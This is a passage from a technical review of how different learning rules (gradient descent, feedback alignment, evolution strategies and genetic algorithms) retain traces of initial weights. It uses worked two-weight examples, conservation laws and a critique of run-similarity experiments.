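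Linear connectivity is harder to predict. The confinement in Di Carlo and colleagues' toy model needs only noise, and evolution strategies and genetic algorithms have plenty of it. But their noise differs from SGD's in size and direction, and a genetic algorithm's mutations may be large enough to move a network out of a basin that SGD would stay in.

Of the conditions that produce critical periods, the exact gradient is the one most in doubt under other learning rules. In the linear model, a pathway's head start matters because the gradient for each layer contains the product of the weights in all the other layers of that pathway. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed matrices, so stronger weights in a pathway's upper layers no longer proportionally strengthen the learning signal to the layers below. The weights of the lower layers still affect learning through the activity they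 pass upwards. Whether that is enough to produce winner-take-all competition depends on the update rule.

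## Theory: what each update rule remembers of its starting point

A network with two weights is small enough to solve by hand under each of these update rules, and it shows which traces of the initial weights last until the end of training. The input weight $w_1$ multiplies the input $x$, and the output weight $w_2$ multiplies the result, so the output is $w_1w_2x$. The correct output is $x$ itself. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is

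$$L=\tfrac12\,(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

Every pair of weights with $w_1w_2=1$ is a perfect solution. These pairs form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. They all compute the same function, so solutions reached through different histories can differ only in internal structure, meaning which branch the weights are on and where they are along it.

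### Gradient flow keeps the imbalance between layers

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. One unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. Writing $r=1-w_1w_2$ for the remaining error, the two weights change as

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=r\,w_2,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=r\,w_1$$

Both $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ therefore change at the same rate, $2r\,w_1w_2$, so the imbalance $w_2^2-w_1^2$ is a conserved quantity, which keeps its initial value throughout training.

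A network that starts near zero has almost no imbalance, so it must end near (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The initial signs determine which, because the sum $w_1+w_2$ changes at the rate $r(w_1+w_2)$ and so never changes sign. If the two weights start with opposite signs, the one larger in magnitude determines the endpoint. A network that starts at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49), however long it trains, because the difference of the squares has to stay at 4.

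A disturbance during training has the same kind of lasting effect. Raising $w_1$ to 1.5 in a network that has reached (1, 1) leads gradient flow to a different perfect solution, at about (1.34, 0.74). A disturbance can thus change the imbalance at any time, but the branch is easy to change only near the origin, where a tiny push reverses the sign of $w_1 + w_2$.

Networks at different points on the hyperbola compute the same function but differ in how sensitive they are to changes in their weights. At a solution, the largest curvature of the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.47 at (2.06, 0.49), so random disturbances to the weights raise the loss of the unbalanced network more. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) links imbalance to sharpness in this way for linear networks with any number of one-unit layers.

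Larger networks have conserved quantities for the same reason. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive them from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss unaltered whatever the data. They treat three kinds:

| Symmetry | Where it occurs | What gradient flow conserves |
|---|---|---|
| rescaling | units with $\max(0,\cdot)$ or linear outputs | squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights |
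| shifting | weights leading into a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | the sum of the shifted weights |
| scaling | weights followed by batch normalisation, which standardises a unit's input | the squared length of the weights |

The balance between layers that Kleinman and colleagues assumed in their model of critical periods is an example of the rescaling row. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) cites a proof by Marcotte and colleagues that, for a network with one hidden layer of $\max(0,\cdot)$ units, the rescaling quantities are the only conserved quantities, with one per hidden unit. These quantities hold a small part of the information in the initial weights. The initial weights can also affect the result by selecting a basin, as the initial signs do in the two-weight network, and no conservation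 law describes this effect.

### Feedback alignment moves the choice to the feedback weights

Under FA the output weight follows its gradient as before. The input weight receives the error through a fixed random number $B$, which takes the place of $w_2$ in the backward pass:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=B\,r,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=r\,w_1$$

Now $2Bw_2$ and $w_1^2$ both change at the rate $2B\,r\,w_1$, so the conserved quantity is $2Bw_2-w_1^2$. *Learning in the Machine* (2016), an analysis of random feedback in small networks, solves this system completely. *Learning in the Machine* (2016) proves that as long as $B$ is not zero, training always reaches a perfect solution, and that the final $w_1$ is a root of the cubic

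$$w_1^3+\big(2B\,w_2(0)-w_1(0)^2\big)\,w_1-2B=0$$

where $w_1(0)$ and $w_2(0)$ are the initial weights. From near zero the middle term vanishes, and $w_1$ ends at the cube root of $2B$. The outcomes for several starting points are as follows.

| Initial $(w_1, w_2)$ | Gradient flow | FA with $B=1$ | FA with $B=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| near zero, both positive | (1, 1) | (1.26, 0.79) | (−1.26, −0.79) |
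| near zero, both negative | (−1, −1) | (1.26, 0.79) | (−1.26, −0.79) |
| (2, 0) | (2.06, 0.49) | (2.21, 0.45) | (1.68, 0.60) |
| (−2, 0) | (−2.06, −0.49) | (−1.68, −0.60) | (−2.21, −0.45) |

When FA training starts near zero, the sign of $B$ determines the branch and the signs of the initial weights have no influence. This is because the FA update to $w_1$ at the origin is $B$, which pushes every run the same way. The gradient is zero at the origin, so gradient flow leaves the neighbourhood only by amplifying the small initial weights, which depend on the seed.

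A large initial imbalance can still override $B$, as the last two rows show. With $B=1$, a network that starts at (−1.7, 0) crosses to the positive branch and ends near (1.98, 0.51), while one that starts at (−1.8, 0) stops on the negative branch near (−1.31, −0.76). The boundary is at $-\sqrt3 \approx -1.73$, where the cubic acquires extra roots. Gradient flow takes both networks to the negative branch.

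Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) plotted the flow for the same two-weight network with $B=1$ in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, the preprint that introduced FA. They call the negative branch "bad" because the feedback and output weights have opposite signs there, and they note that starting near zero avoids it. Part of that branch is also unstable. FA settles only at solutions where $Bw_2+w_1^2$ is positive, so with $B=1$ it moves away from (−0.5, −2), a perfect solution where gradient flow would stay.

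For a linear network with many units, let $W_0$ be the matrix of input weights, $W$ the output weights, $B$ the feedback matrix and $E$ the target matrix minus the network's own matrix $WW_0$. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, FA gives

$$\dot W_0=BE,\qquad \dot W=EW_0^{\top}$$

Multiplying the first equation on the right by $W_0^{\top}$ gives $\dot W_0W_0^{\top}=BEW_0^{\top}=B\dot W$. Adding the transpose of each side and integrating over time leads to the relation that Lillicrap and colleagues use:

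$$BW+W^{\top}B^{\top}=W_0W_0^{\top}+C$$

The initial weights determine the constant matrix $C$. With one unit per layer, the relation reduces to $2Bw_2=w_1^2+C$, so $C$ is the conserved quantity of the small example. If the initial weights are tiny, $C$ is close to zero, and the relation ties the output weights to $B$ and the input weights alone. Replacing $B$ with $W^{\top}$ and repeating the steps gives the law for gradient flow, in which $W_0W_0^{\top}-W^{\top}W$ is constant.

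The calculation also works for ReLU units without biases. For each unit, twice the dot product of its feedback and output weights, minus the squared length of its input weights, stays fixed. This extends the conservation law beyond linear networks, but not the proof by Lillicrap and colleagues that FA drives the error to zero. That proof requires a linear network, continuous time, linearly independent columns in $B$, and $C=0$. Only starting with every forward weight at zero guarantees $C=0$ for every $B$.

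*Learning in the Machine* removes the condition on the initial weights for chains of any length with one unit per layer. Under FA, each weight in such a chain is a quadratic function of the weight before it, plus a constant that the initial weights determine. A chain of $L$ weights therefore has $L-1$ such constants, the same number as under gradient flow, though the constants themselves are different.

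### When the feedback weights change the function itself

In these examples FA always finds a perfect solution. But a network with too few hidden units cannot fit the target exactly, and then the feedback matrix affects what the network computes. Garg and Vempala (2021), in *How and When Random Feedback Works*, study this case by approximating a matrix $Y$ with a product of two narrower ones, which is equivalent to training a linear network with one hidden layer. They prove that FA finds the best solution if the network has at least as many hidden units as the rank of $Y$ (its number of independent patterns), but can be far from the best with fewer. In their simulation with a 500-by-500 matrix and 50 hidden units, FA was optimal when the rank was 50 and clearly worse than gradient descent when it was 500.

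Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, and the target doubles the first input and copies the second. Gradient flow learns only the stronger pattern, the doubling, from almost any starting point, which leaves a squared error of 1. Feedback alignment (FA) stops changing the hidden unit only when the sum of the output errors, weighted by the feedback weights, is zero. With feedback weights (1, 1), the hidden unit ends up responding to the two inputs in the ratio 2 to 1, and the error is 1.6. With feedback weights (1, 3), the ratio is 2 to 3 and the error is 3.08. The initial weights affect only how the strength of the learned mapping is divided between the layers.

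In such a bottleneck, gradient flow produces the same function for nearly every seed, while the function FA produces depends on its random feedback weights. Garg and Vempala also prove that the two methods' hidden representations can be almost orthogonal even when their errors are nearly equal. Comparisons of FA runs should therefore vary the feedback matrices and the initial weights separately. In these linear models, the feedback matrices account for most of the variation as long as the initial weights are small.

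*Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) proves that FA converges in a nonlinear case, but finds that the forward weights may fail to align with the feedback weights as the network gets wider, unless a penalty on the weights encourages it. The proof uses a method for networks so wide that each weight stays close to its initial value. Garg and Vempala describe alignment as robust at the sizes people normally use, and experiments with DFA have measured it directly.

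### Finite steps and minibatch noise erode what gradient flow conserves

Real training takes steps of finite size, and these break the conservation laws slightly. One step of gradient descent on the two-weight network changes the weights to $w_1+\eta r w_2$ and $w_2+\eta r w_1$. Subtracting the squares gives an exact result:

$$(w_2^2-w_1^2)_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta^2r^2)\,(w_2^2-w_1^2)_{\text{old}}$$

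Each step multiplies the imbalance by a factor less than one as long as there is still error to correct. Starting from (2, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the network keeps about 98.5% of its initial imbalance after training. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights overshoot, the error stays large for longer, and the network ends near (1.46, 0.68) with only 42% of the imbalance left. Ginsburg derives the same kind of factor for longer chains and notes that the imbalance may stay large if the loss falls too quickly.

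Larger steps place a limit on how much imbalance can survive. Gradient descent cannot settle at a solution where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, and networks often train close to this limit, with the weights bouncing from side to side. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. For the two-weight network, Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis show that the bouncing reduces the imbalance $h$ until the network can settle, after which whatever remains is frozen. With a target product of 1, what remains satisfies

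$$|h_\infty|\le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta^2}-1}$$

A learning rate of 0.5 allows an imbalance of up to 3.46, and a rate of 0.9 allows up to 0.97. The analysis averages over the bouncing and does not yet establish how many conservation laws survive in larger networks. Kunin and colleagues took a related approach with a continuous model that includes the finite learning rate, and checked its predictions on VGG-16 trained to classify small photographs.

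Minibatch noise is more effective, because it can continue after the average error has reached zero. The formula above also holds for a single batch, if $r$ is replaced by that batch's own error signal, $g$. On noisy data, individual batches still pull the network up or down when the average pull is zero, and each pull removes a fraction $\eta^2g^2$ of the imbalance. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the resulting rule the law of balance. For two weights it is

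$$\frac{d}{dt}\,|w_2^2-w_1^2|=-\frac{\eta}{S}\,C_0\,|w_2^2-w_1^2|$$

where $S$ is the batch size and $C_0$ is the variance, across examples, of the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $w_1w_2$. Suppose that every input is 1 or −1 and that the training targets contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $C_0$ is 0.25 at the solution. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of one example, the law predicts that half the imbalance disappears every 277 steps or so, and with batches of 100 it takes about 28,000 steps. If the targets contain no errors, $C_0$ is zero at the solution and the remaining imbalance stays.

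In larger networks, SGD balances the gradient noise of the two layers, and their weights need not end up the same size. Ziyin and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units on synthetic data and found that the two layers' noise terms became equal, while their weights became only roughly equal in size. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the result to other symmetries and concludes that gradient noise should be balanced between the layers of a deep network at the end of training. An imbalance determined by the data then replaces the initial one. The law of balance treats SGD as a continuous random process, which is a good approximation only for small learning rates.

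The same algebra gives a different result for FA. One noisy step changes the input weight by $-\eta Bg$ and the output weight by $-\eta g w_1$, so the conserved quantity falls by exactly $\eta^2B^2g^2$. It falls whatever its value, so the noise never balances the weights. With the noisy targets above, $B=1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of one, a network that has reached (1.26, 0.79) drifts to about (2, 0.5) over roughly 1,000 steps, while the product of its weights fluctuates around 1. At small learning rates, the gap between two runs' conserved quantities stays roughly the same, but it matters less as both runs drift. This prediction comes from a two-weight model with a constant learning rate, and a penalty on large weights would counteract the drift.

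### Evolution strategies: the smoothing that removes the imbalance

An ideal evolution strategy, with an unlimited number of perturbed copies, follows the gradient of their average score. If the noise in each weight has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss of the perturbed two-weight networks is

$$\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2+\tfrac12\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)+\tfrac12\sigma^4$$

The last term is constant. The middle one is a penalty on large weights, and it makes each weight shrink at a rate proportional to its size. The imbalance then obeys

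$$w_2^2-w_1^2=\big(w_2^2-w_1^2\big)_{t=0}\;e^{-2\sigma^2t}$$

Under an ideal ES, the initial imbalance has a half-life of $\ln 2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is about 35 time units at $\sigma=0.1$ (3,500 updates at a step size of 0.01) and about 350,000 at $\sigma=0.001$. Ginsburg derives the same exponential decay for gradient descent with an explicit penalty on the weights. An ideal ES therefore removes the imbalance completely if it runs long enough, but with very small perturbations no realistic run is long enough for the smoothing alone to do it.

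This half-life applies only to a network with one input and one output. In a linear network with $n$ uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, one hidden layer and $n$ outputs, the noise in each weight affects the squared error many times over, and the imbalance decays $n$ times as fast. With 100 inputs and outputs, the half-life at $\sigma=0.001$ falls to about 3,500 time units.

Some dependence on the starting point remains after smoothing. The sum $w_1+w_2$ still keeps its sign, so an ideal ES that starts near zero with a positive sum ends on the positive branch, at $w_1=w_2=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}$. If adding the same number to every weight in a group never changes the loss, it never changes the averaged loss either, so an ideal ES also conserves the sum of those weights, as gradient flow does.

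### When an evolution strategy follows the gradient

The penalty is also the difference between the ideal ES update and the true gradient. In the two-weight network it equals $\sigma^2$ times the weights, so an ES that follows the gradient more closely also preserves the initial imbalance for longer. Sarkar and colleagues asked how small $\sigma$ must be for the expected update to match the gradient in a network with $d$ weights. Gaussian noise places the perturbed copies at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the parent, and their scores give the local slope only if the score is nearly linear over that distance.

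They found three regimes as the number of weights $d$ grows. If $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$, the expected update approaches the true gradient. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the update can retain the effects of higher derivatives, and if it shrinks more slowly, the error can grow without limit even for smooth scores. For scores that are cubic functions of the weights, the error grows as $\sigma^2d$. $1/\sqrt d$ is 0.001 for a million weights and about 0.00003 for a billion, but these values only show how $\sigma$ must scale and are not cut-offs for any particular network.

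The score may jump or have kinks far from the parent, provided that it is smooth near the parent, does not grow too fast far away, and has a gradient whose size does not increase with $d$. The theorem describes the expected update, but a real ES has to estimate it from a limited population. If the score is linear over the region the copies explore, and the constant part of the scores is removed, the gradient estimated from $n$ copies contains random error whose expected squared length is $(d+1)/n$ times that of the true gradient. With a million weights and 1,000 copies, only about 0.1% of the squared length of an update lies along the gradient. Small steps can still make progress, because errors in successive updates are independent and tend to cancel, while the gradient persists.

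This random error also differs from minibatch noise in direction. In the two-weight network, every batch pulls the weights along the direction $(w_2,w_1)$, which is perpendicular to the valley of perfect solutions at any solution. SGD noise therefore cannot push the network directly along the valley. ES noise points in all directions, so it makes the network wander along the valley. When Ziyin and colleagues added equal noise in every direction to ordinary gradient descent on the two-weight problem, with nothing to counteract this wandering, the imbalance diverged.

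In ES, the smoothing penalty counteracts the wandering. Near the balanced solution, with the negative loss as the reward, the noise and the penalty reach an equilibrium in which the imbalance fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{6\alpha/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. For $\alpha=0.1$ and 100 copies this is 0.08. The value does not depend on $\sigma$, although a smaller $\sigma$ means a longer wait for the equilibrium. (If the rewards have a large constant part that the program does not subtract, the noise is much stronger.)

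Two such runs would end with slightly different imbalances, but the differences would come from recent noise, and the effect of an early change to the imbalance would have faded. The imbalance therefore shows run-to-run variability without steerability. Early changes can, however, have a lasting effect on which branch the network takes. The gradient is weak near the origin, so the first few random updates can decide the sign of $w_1+w_2$. Once the network has moved well away from the origin, small perturbations are very unlikely to reverse that sign.

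### Common descent in genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm follows neither a gradient nor an average, and its path dependence comes mainly from inheritance. In the version without crossover, $T$ parents produce each new generation. If all networks score equally, chance alone picks the parents. Two parents in one generation then come from the same parent in the previous generation with probability $1/T$, and their common ancestor is on average $T$ generations back.

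The common ancestor of all $T$ parents is further back. When $k$ separate lines of descent remain, there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs that could merge, so the expected wait for the next merger is about $2T/(k(k-1))$ generations. Adding up the waits gives

$$\sum_{k=2}^{T}\frac{2T}{k(k-1)}=2T\Big(1-\frac1T\Big)=2(T-1)$$

With 20 parents, the population's lines of descent, traced back, take an average of 38 generations to merge into one, and the last two lines take more than half of that time to merge. After a few hundred generations, the whole population almost certainly descends from one member of the initial population.

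Selection makes lines of descent merge sooner, because a good network leaves more descendants among the next parents. If parent $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of them, two of the next parents have the same parent with probability about $\sum_ip_i^2$. Without selection, this is $1/T$ for $T$ parents. If one of 20 parents supplies half of the next parents and the others share the rest equally, it is 0.26. If this happens in every generation, two lines merge after about four generations on average instead of 20.

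Chance events early in evolution can therefore permanently determine which solution a population reaches. In the two-weight network, the positive and negative branches score equally well, so a population that starts near zero may contain networks heading for both. Eventually all the surviving networks descend from a single ancestor, and only one branch remains. To return to the lost branch, the population would have to cross the region around the origin, where the loss is 0.5 and selection discards networks. With mutations of standard deviation 0.1, a direct jump from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) covers 28 standard deviations.

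Every network still inherits the founder's values for weights that have no effect on the score, but mutations gradually obscure them. After $G$ generations the accumulated mutations have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt G$, so with $\sigma=0.002$ they are as large as an initial difference of 0.1 between two founders after 2,500 generations. A genetic algorithm can thus stay in the same basin while losing most of the detail of its initial weights.

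Members of an evolved population resemble each other partly because they inherited the same weights, so 1,000 networks from one run are not 1,000 independent runs. Their similarity does not show that evolution would find the same solution again. Testing that requires several populations with different founders. Altering one of 20 parents early in a neutral run has only a 5% chance of affecting the final population, because descendants of the other parents usually replace its line. By contrast, an early change to the scoring rule affects every line.

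The figure of $2T$ generations applies to a single population with a constant number of parents and no differences in score, and it does not account for the unaltered copy of the best network. With crossover, a network has two parents and can inherit different weights from different founders. Each weight still eventually traces back to a single ancestor, but that ancestor may differ between weights, so the finished network may combine parts of several initial networks.

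## Experiments with local learning rules

In the two-weight network, the random feedback weights influenced the solution more than the initial weights did, provided the initial weights were small. Refinetti and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger, nonlinear networks trained with direct feedback alignment (DFA), a local rule, and measured how far repeated runs diverge. Their comparison with backpropagation is less fair than it first appears.

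### Align, then memorise

Refinetti and colleagues began with a network small enough to analyse. A "student" network with $K$ hidden units learns from a stream of random inputs to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network with $M$ hidden units and fixed random weights. Both networks have one output, so the feedback is a single random number $F_k$ for each hidden unit $k$.

Suppose that the student's weights all start at zero, that its units have an S-shaped response, and that the weight vectors of the teacher's hidden units are orthogonal. The student's output weights $v_k$ then begin to grow as

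$$v_k(t)\approx\frac{\eta^2}{\pi^2}\,\lVert\tilde v\rVert^2\,F_k\,t^2$$

where $\tilde v$ is the vector of the teacher's output weights. Every $v_k$ is proportional to $F_k$. Backpropagation would send the error to unit $k$ through $v_k$, so once the output weights line up with the feedback, the DFA update points in the same direction as the true gradient. This is the alignment phase. Output weights that merely copy a random vector cannot fit the teacher, however, and the test error stops falling for a while. In the memorisation phase that follows, the output weights move away from $F$ towards values that do fit.

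Several solutions fit equally well. If a unit's response is S-shaped and symmetric about zero, flipping the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. If the teacher has two hidden units with output weights 1 and 0.5, a student of the same size has eight perfect solutions, because it can put the units in either order and choose either sign for each. Backpropagation can reach any of them, depending on the initial weights. DFA reaches the one whose output weights overlap most with $F$. If the feedback weights in $F$ are 2 and −1, that solution has output weights 1 and −0.5. Refinetti and colleagues call this selection degeneracy breaking.

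Other researchers dispute parts of this account. Garg and Vempala found that the two phases separate cleanly only in simple cases, and that in general the error can rise and fall many times. Chu and Bacho (2023), in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network on MNIST with FA, and the alignment between its forward and feedback weights did not reach 0.1 within ten epochs, where 1 is perfect alignment. A network that started with forward weights equal to its feedback weights learned less well than one that started unaligned, although they showed only one example of this. These objections concern how FA learns, and the feedback could still select the solution even if alignment and memorisation overlap.

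### When the feedback decides whether learning succeeds

Degeneracy breaking can also cause training to fail. A ReLU unit computes $\max(0,\cdot)$, so flipping the signs of its weights does change the output. A student made of ReLU units must therefore give its output weights the same signs as the teacher's, while DFA pushes them towards the signs of the feedback. If the teacher has $M$ positive output weights, the student can succeed only if at least $M$ of its $K$ feedback numbers are positive. Each number is positive with probability one half, so the probability of success is

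$$P(\text{learn})=\frac{1}{2^K}\sum_{k=M}^{K}\binom{K}{k}$$

To match a teacher with two hidden units, the student needs at least two positive feedback numbers. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this is 1/4 when the student has two hidden units, 1/2 when it has three, and about 0.96 when it has eight. In the simulations of Refinetti and colleagues, students with three hidden units reached zero test error when two feedback numbers were positive, and settled at a higher error when only one or none was.

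Whether the student succeeds therefore depends on a random draw made before training. The students in these simulations started with small weights, and a large initial imbalance might override the feedback, as it did in the two-weight network. Extra units make failure rarer, so anyone who looks only at a wide network's test scores can miss this source of variability between runs.

### The ten-run test

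To test whether degeneracy breaking happens in deep networks, Refinetti and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four layers and 100 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They used SGD without momentum or a penalty on large weights for 1,000 epochs and averaged the results over ten runs. They trained some networks with backpropagation and others with DFA. The DFA networks started from different initial weights but used the same feedback matrices.

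Refinetti and colleagues then combined the weights of each trained network into one vector and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of networks, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was at most 0.01 under backpropagation and between 0.5 and 1 under DFA, although the training loss curves were very similar for the two methods. They conclude that backpropagation runs reach very distinct minima, whereas DFA runs converge towards one region of the loss landscape that the feedback matrices determine.

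We can convert the DFA similarity into a shared fraction. Suppose each final weight vector is the sum of a part common to all runs and a part specific to its own run, and that the specific parts are perpendicular to each other and to the common part. The cosine similarity is then the common part's share of the squared length, so a similarity of 0.5 means that half of the squared length is common. The other half may include traces of the initial weights that training never erased.

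### What the backpropagation figure means

The figure of 0.01 is weak evidence that backpropagation found different solutions, because permutation symmetry alone would produce a figure this low. Randomly shuffling the 100 hidden units in a trained network's first layer leaves, on average, one unit in its place. If the units' weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between the original and shuffled input weights is about 0.01, even though the two networks compute the same function.

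Hidden units are interchangeable under backpropagation, so the initial weights determine which unit learns which feature. By contrast, in DFA with fixed feedback, row $k$ of a layer's feedback matrix determines how unit $k$ responds to each kind of error. Because this row is the same in every run, units with the same index are in a sense already matched across runs before training begins.

A fair comparison would first reorder the units of the backpropagation networks to match each other, as Git Re-Basin does. Ainsworth and colleagues found no loss barrier between two MNIST networks after this matching, so it might also raise the similarity of the backpropagation runs well above 0.01. The size of the increase is hard to predict because their networks were wider than 100 units, and matching works better in wider networks.

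Cosine similarity also doesn't reliably indicate the error barrier between two networks. The earlier pair of small networks that compute $|x|$ and differ only by a rescaling of 10 have a cosine similarity of 0.71, well within the DFA range, yet the barrier between them is 4.1. The ten-run test shows that DFA runs with shared feedback have similar weights, but not whether they are linearly connected or give the same answers on unfamiliar inputs.

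### Redrawing the feedback

Refinetti and colleagues kept the feedback matrices fixed across runs, but an engineer who changes the seed of a DFA program would normally redraw them too. Their own theory of deep linear networks predicts what would happen. If all weights start at zero, the first update to the first layer is $-\eta F_1e\,x^{\top}$, and every later one also has $F_1$ on its left. The second layer's updates are $-\eta F_2e\,(W_1x)^{\top}$, which puts $F_2$ on the left and $F_1^{\top}$ on the right. The pattern continues upwards:

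$$W_1=F_1A_1,\qquad W_l=F_l\,A_l\,F_{l-1}^{\top},\qquad W_L=A_L\,F_{L-1}^{\top}$$

The matrices $A_l$ depend on the data and the errors. In a network with 100 units per layer and ten outputs, a middle layer has 10,000 weights but $A_l$ has only 100 entries, so little else in the layer can vary once the feedback is fixed.

If two runs have independent feedback matrices, these formulas predict almost no similarity. Even if both runs learn the same $A_l$ with ten equally strong patterns, the cosine similarity would typically be about 0.03 in the first layer and 0.01 in the middle layers. Redrawing the feedback should therefore make DFA runs look as different as backpropagation runs. Matching the units afterwards would help only somewhat because the rows of two random matrices do not pair up exactly, although units in wider layers should have closer counterparts.

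The prediction is only approximate for nonlinear networks, because the weights become less aligned with the feedback during the memorisation phase. Refinetti and colleagues measured the alignment of each layer in a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels shuffled. The second layer's alignment peaked after about 1,000 epochs and then fell, the third layer's peaked after about 2,000, and the last layer's kept rising. The top of a DFA network should therefore reflect its feedback most clearly.

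### Fixed random weights under backpropagation

Backpropagation networks can also have units with fixed identities. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes networks built to have fewer symmetries, for example by fixing some weights at random constants and training the rest. Independently trained networks of this kind were linearly connected even when their units were not matched. This suggests that DFA networks with shared feedback might be connected too, and that the contrast in the ten-run test comes partly from the shared random matrices and not from the local rule itself.

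However, formally removing the symmetry does not always make units keep the same roles across seeds. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* analyses when they do. Two units with different fixed weights may still be nearly interchangeable on the data the network sees, so the fixed weights need to be large and differ in many directions. For $m$ units whose fixed weights vary in $k$ dimensions, the smallest gap between any two units scales as $\sqrt k\,m^{-2/k}$. With 100 units, this expression is 0.0001 for $k=1$ and about 1.3 for $k=10$.

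The theorem concerns weights used in the forward pass, but the same geometry applies to the rows of a feedback matrix, which have one entry per output. The rows are well separated in a classifier with ten classes, but in a wide network with a single output, many units have almost the same feedback, and two of them could easily exchange roles between runs. The high similarity that Refinetti and colleagues measured may therefore depend on having ten outputs.

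In both methods, this consistency also comes with limits on the network. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* proves that a network with large fixed weights and small trainable ones cannot approximate certain targets well. Refinetti and colleagues make a similar point about DFA. In the extreme case of perfect alignment in a linear network, every layer above the first loses its freedom so that the first layer can learn.

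### Solutions that only one rule keeps

Chu and Bacho describe FA as a random walk through the weights, in which the order of the training examples supplies the randomness. The FA update is zero wherever the output error is zero, so FA shares these stopping points with backpropagation. Whether FA stays near one of them depends on what the next update does to the loss. To first order,

$$L\big(w-\Delta^{\mathrm{FA}}\big)\approx L(w)-\nabla L(w)\cdot\Delta^{\mathrm{FA}}$$

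so the loss rises if the FA update $\Delta^{\mathrm{FA}}$ points against the gradient. They conclude that alignment with the gradient is a condition for a solution to be stable under FA, and not necessarily what drives the learning.

Chu and Bacho illustrated this by copying weights between two networks. Both started from the same weights and saw the same MNIST examples in the same order, but one learned with FA and the other with backpropagation, and their weights diverged. When Chu and Bacho copied the FA network's weights into the backpropagation network after 25,000 updates, the two networks stayed close together. When they instead copied the backpropagation network's weights into the FA network, the FA network moved away from the solution that backpropagation had found, and its accuracy dropped immediately.

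In this example, backpropagation stayed at the FA solution, but FA moved away from the backpropagation solution. Likewise, in the two-weight network, gradient flow stays at (−0.5, −2) and FA leaves. So the two rules can have different basins in the same loss landscape, and for a given feedback matrix FA can settle at fewer points. This fits the high similarity between DFA runs. Switching from backpropagation to FA would have had no effect if backpropagation had reduced the error on every example to zero, because the FA update would then also have been zero.

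The solutions FA does keep may also use different internal features. Garg and Vempala derived the near-orthogonal representations for a linear network with one hidden unit, when the target has one strong pattern of strength 1 and many weaker ones of strength $\epsilon$. Gradient flow learns the strong pattern, and FA learns a mixture of all the patterns that depends on the feedback. For a 10,000-by-10,000 target and $\epsilon=0.5$, their bounds put the FA error within 0.08% of the optimum and the overlap between the two hidden representations at 0.08 at most, where 1 would mean identical. Their formula also implies that two FA runs with independently drawn feedback would learn nearly orthogonal representations.

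This example is extreme because the strong pattern accounts for only about 0.04% of the target's squared size, and neither network fits much of the target. Garg and Vempala point out that in their problem the representations can differ in this way only when the best possible error is large. If the network has enough hidden units to fit the target exactly, both rules learn representations that span the same patterns.

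### The scale of the initial weights

Even when the feedback determines which solution a network reaches, the initial weights can affect how well it learns. Chu and Bacho multiplied the random initial weights by different factors and trained each network with FA for 50 epochs, averaging over three repetitions. Final accuracy fell roughly linearly as the initial weights got larger. One possible explanation is that small initial weights allow faster alignment. Chu and Bacho propose another, that large initial weights make the first updates much smaller, so the network explores more slowly.

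Similar effects occur in recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. The standard way to train them is backpropagation through time (BPTT), which carries the error back through every past time step. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2024) found in *How Initial Connectivity Shapes Biologically Plausible Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* that the size of the initial weights strongly influences how well these networks learn with biologically plausible rules, much as it does with BPTT.

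Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025), in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, compared backpropagation through time (BPTT) with e-prop, a local rule that drops the parts of the gradient a connection could not compute from nearby signals. They measured how closely the trained networks' activity resembled recordings from animals' brains. At equal accuracy, networks trained with the two rules resembled the recordings to a similar degree, and the architecture and initial conditions could matter more than the choice of rule.

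The experimenter chooses the scale of the initial weights, so these results concern steerability, not variability between seeds. They also may not extend to all local rules, because e-prop can be very close to exact gradient descent. In a network trained to keep a humanoid robot balanced, *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the e-prop and BPTT updates for the recurrent weights. A rule that nearly reproduces the gradient should show most of the path dependence of gradient descent, whereas the updates from FA with fresh random feedback are initially unrelated to the gradient.

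### Seeds in comparisons with the brain

Several studies train networks with different local rules and several seeds, but compare each network with a brain instead of with the other networks. They usually do this with representational similarity analysis, in which researchers tabulate how differently a network responds to each pair of images, make the same table from brain recordings, and correlate the two. Reordering the network's hidden units does not change its table.

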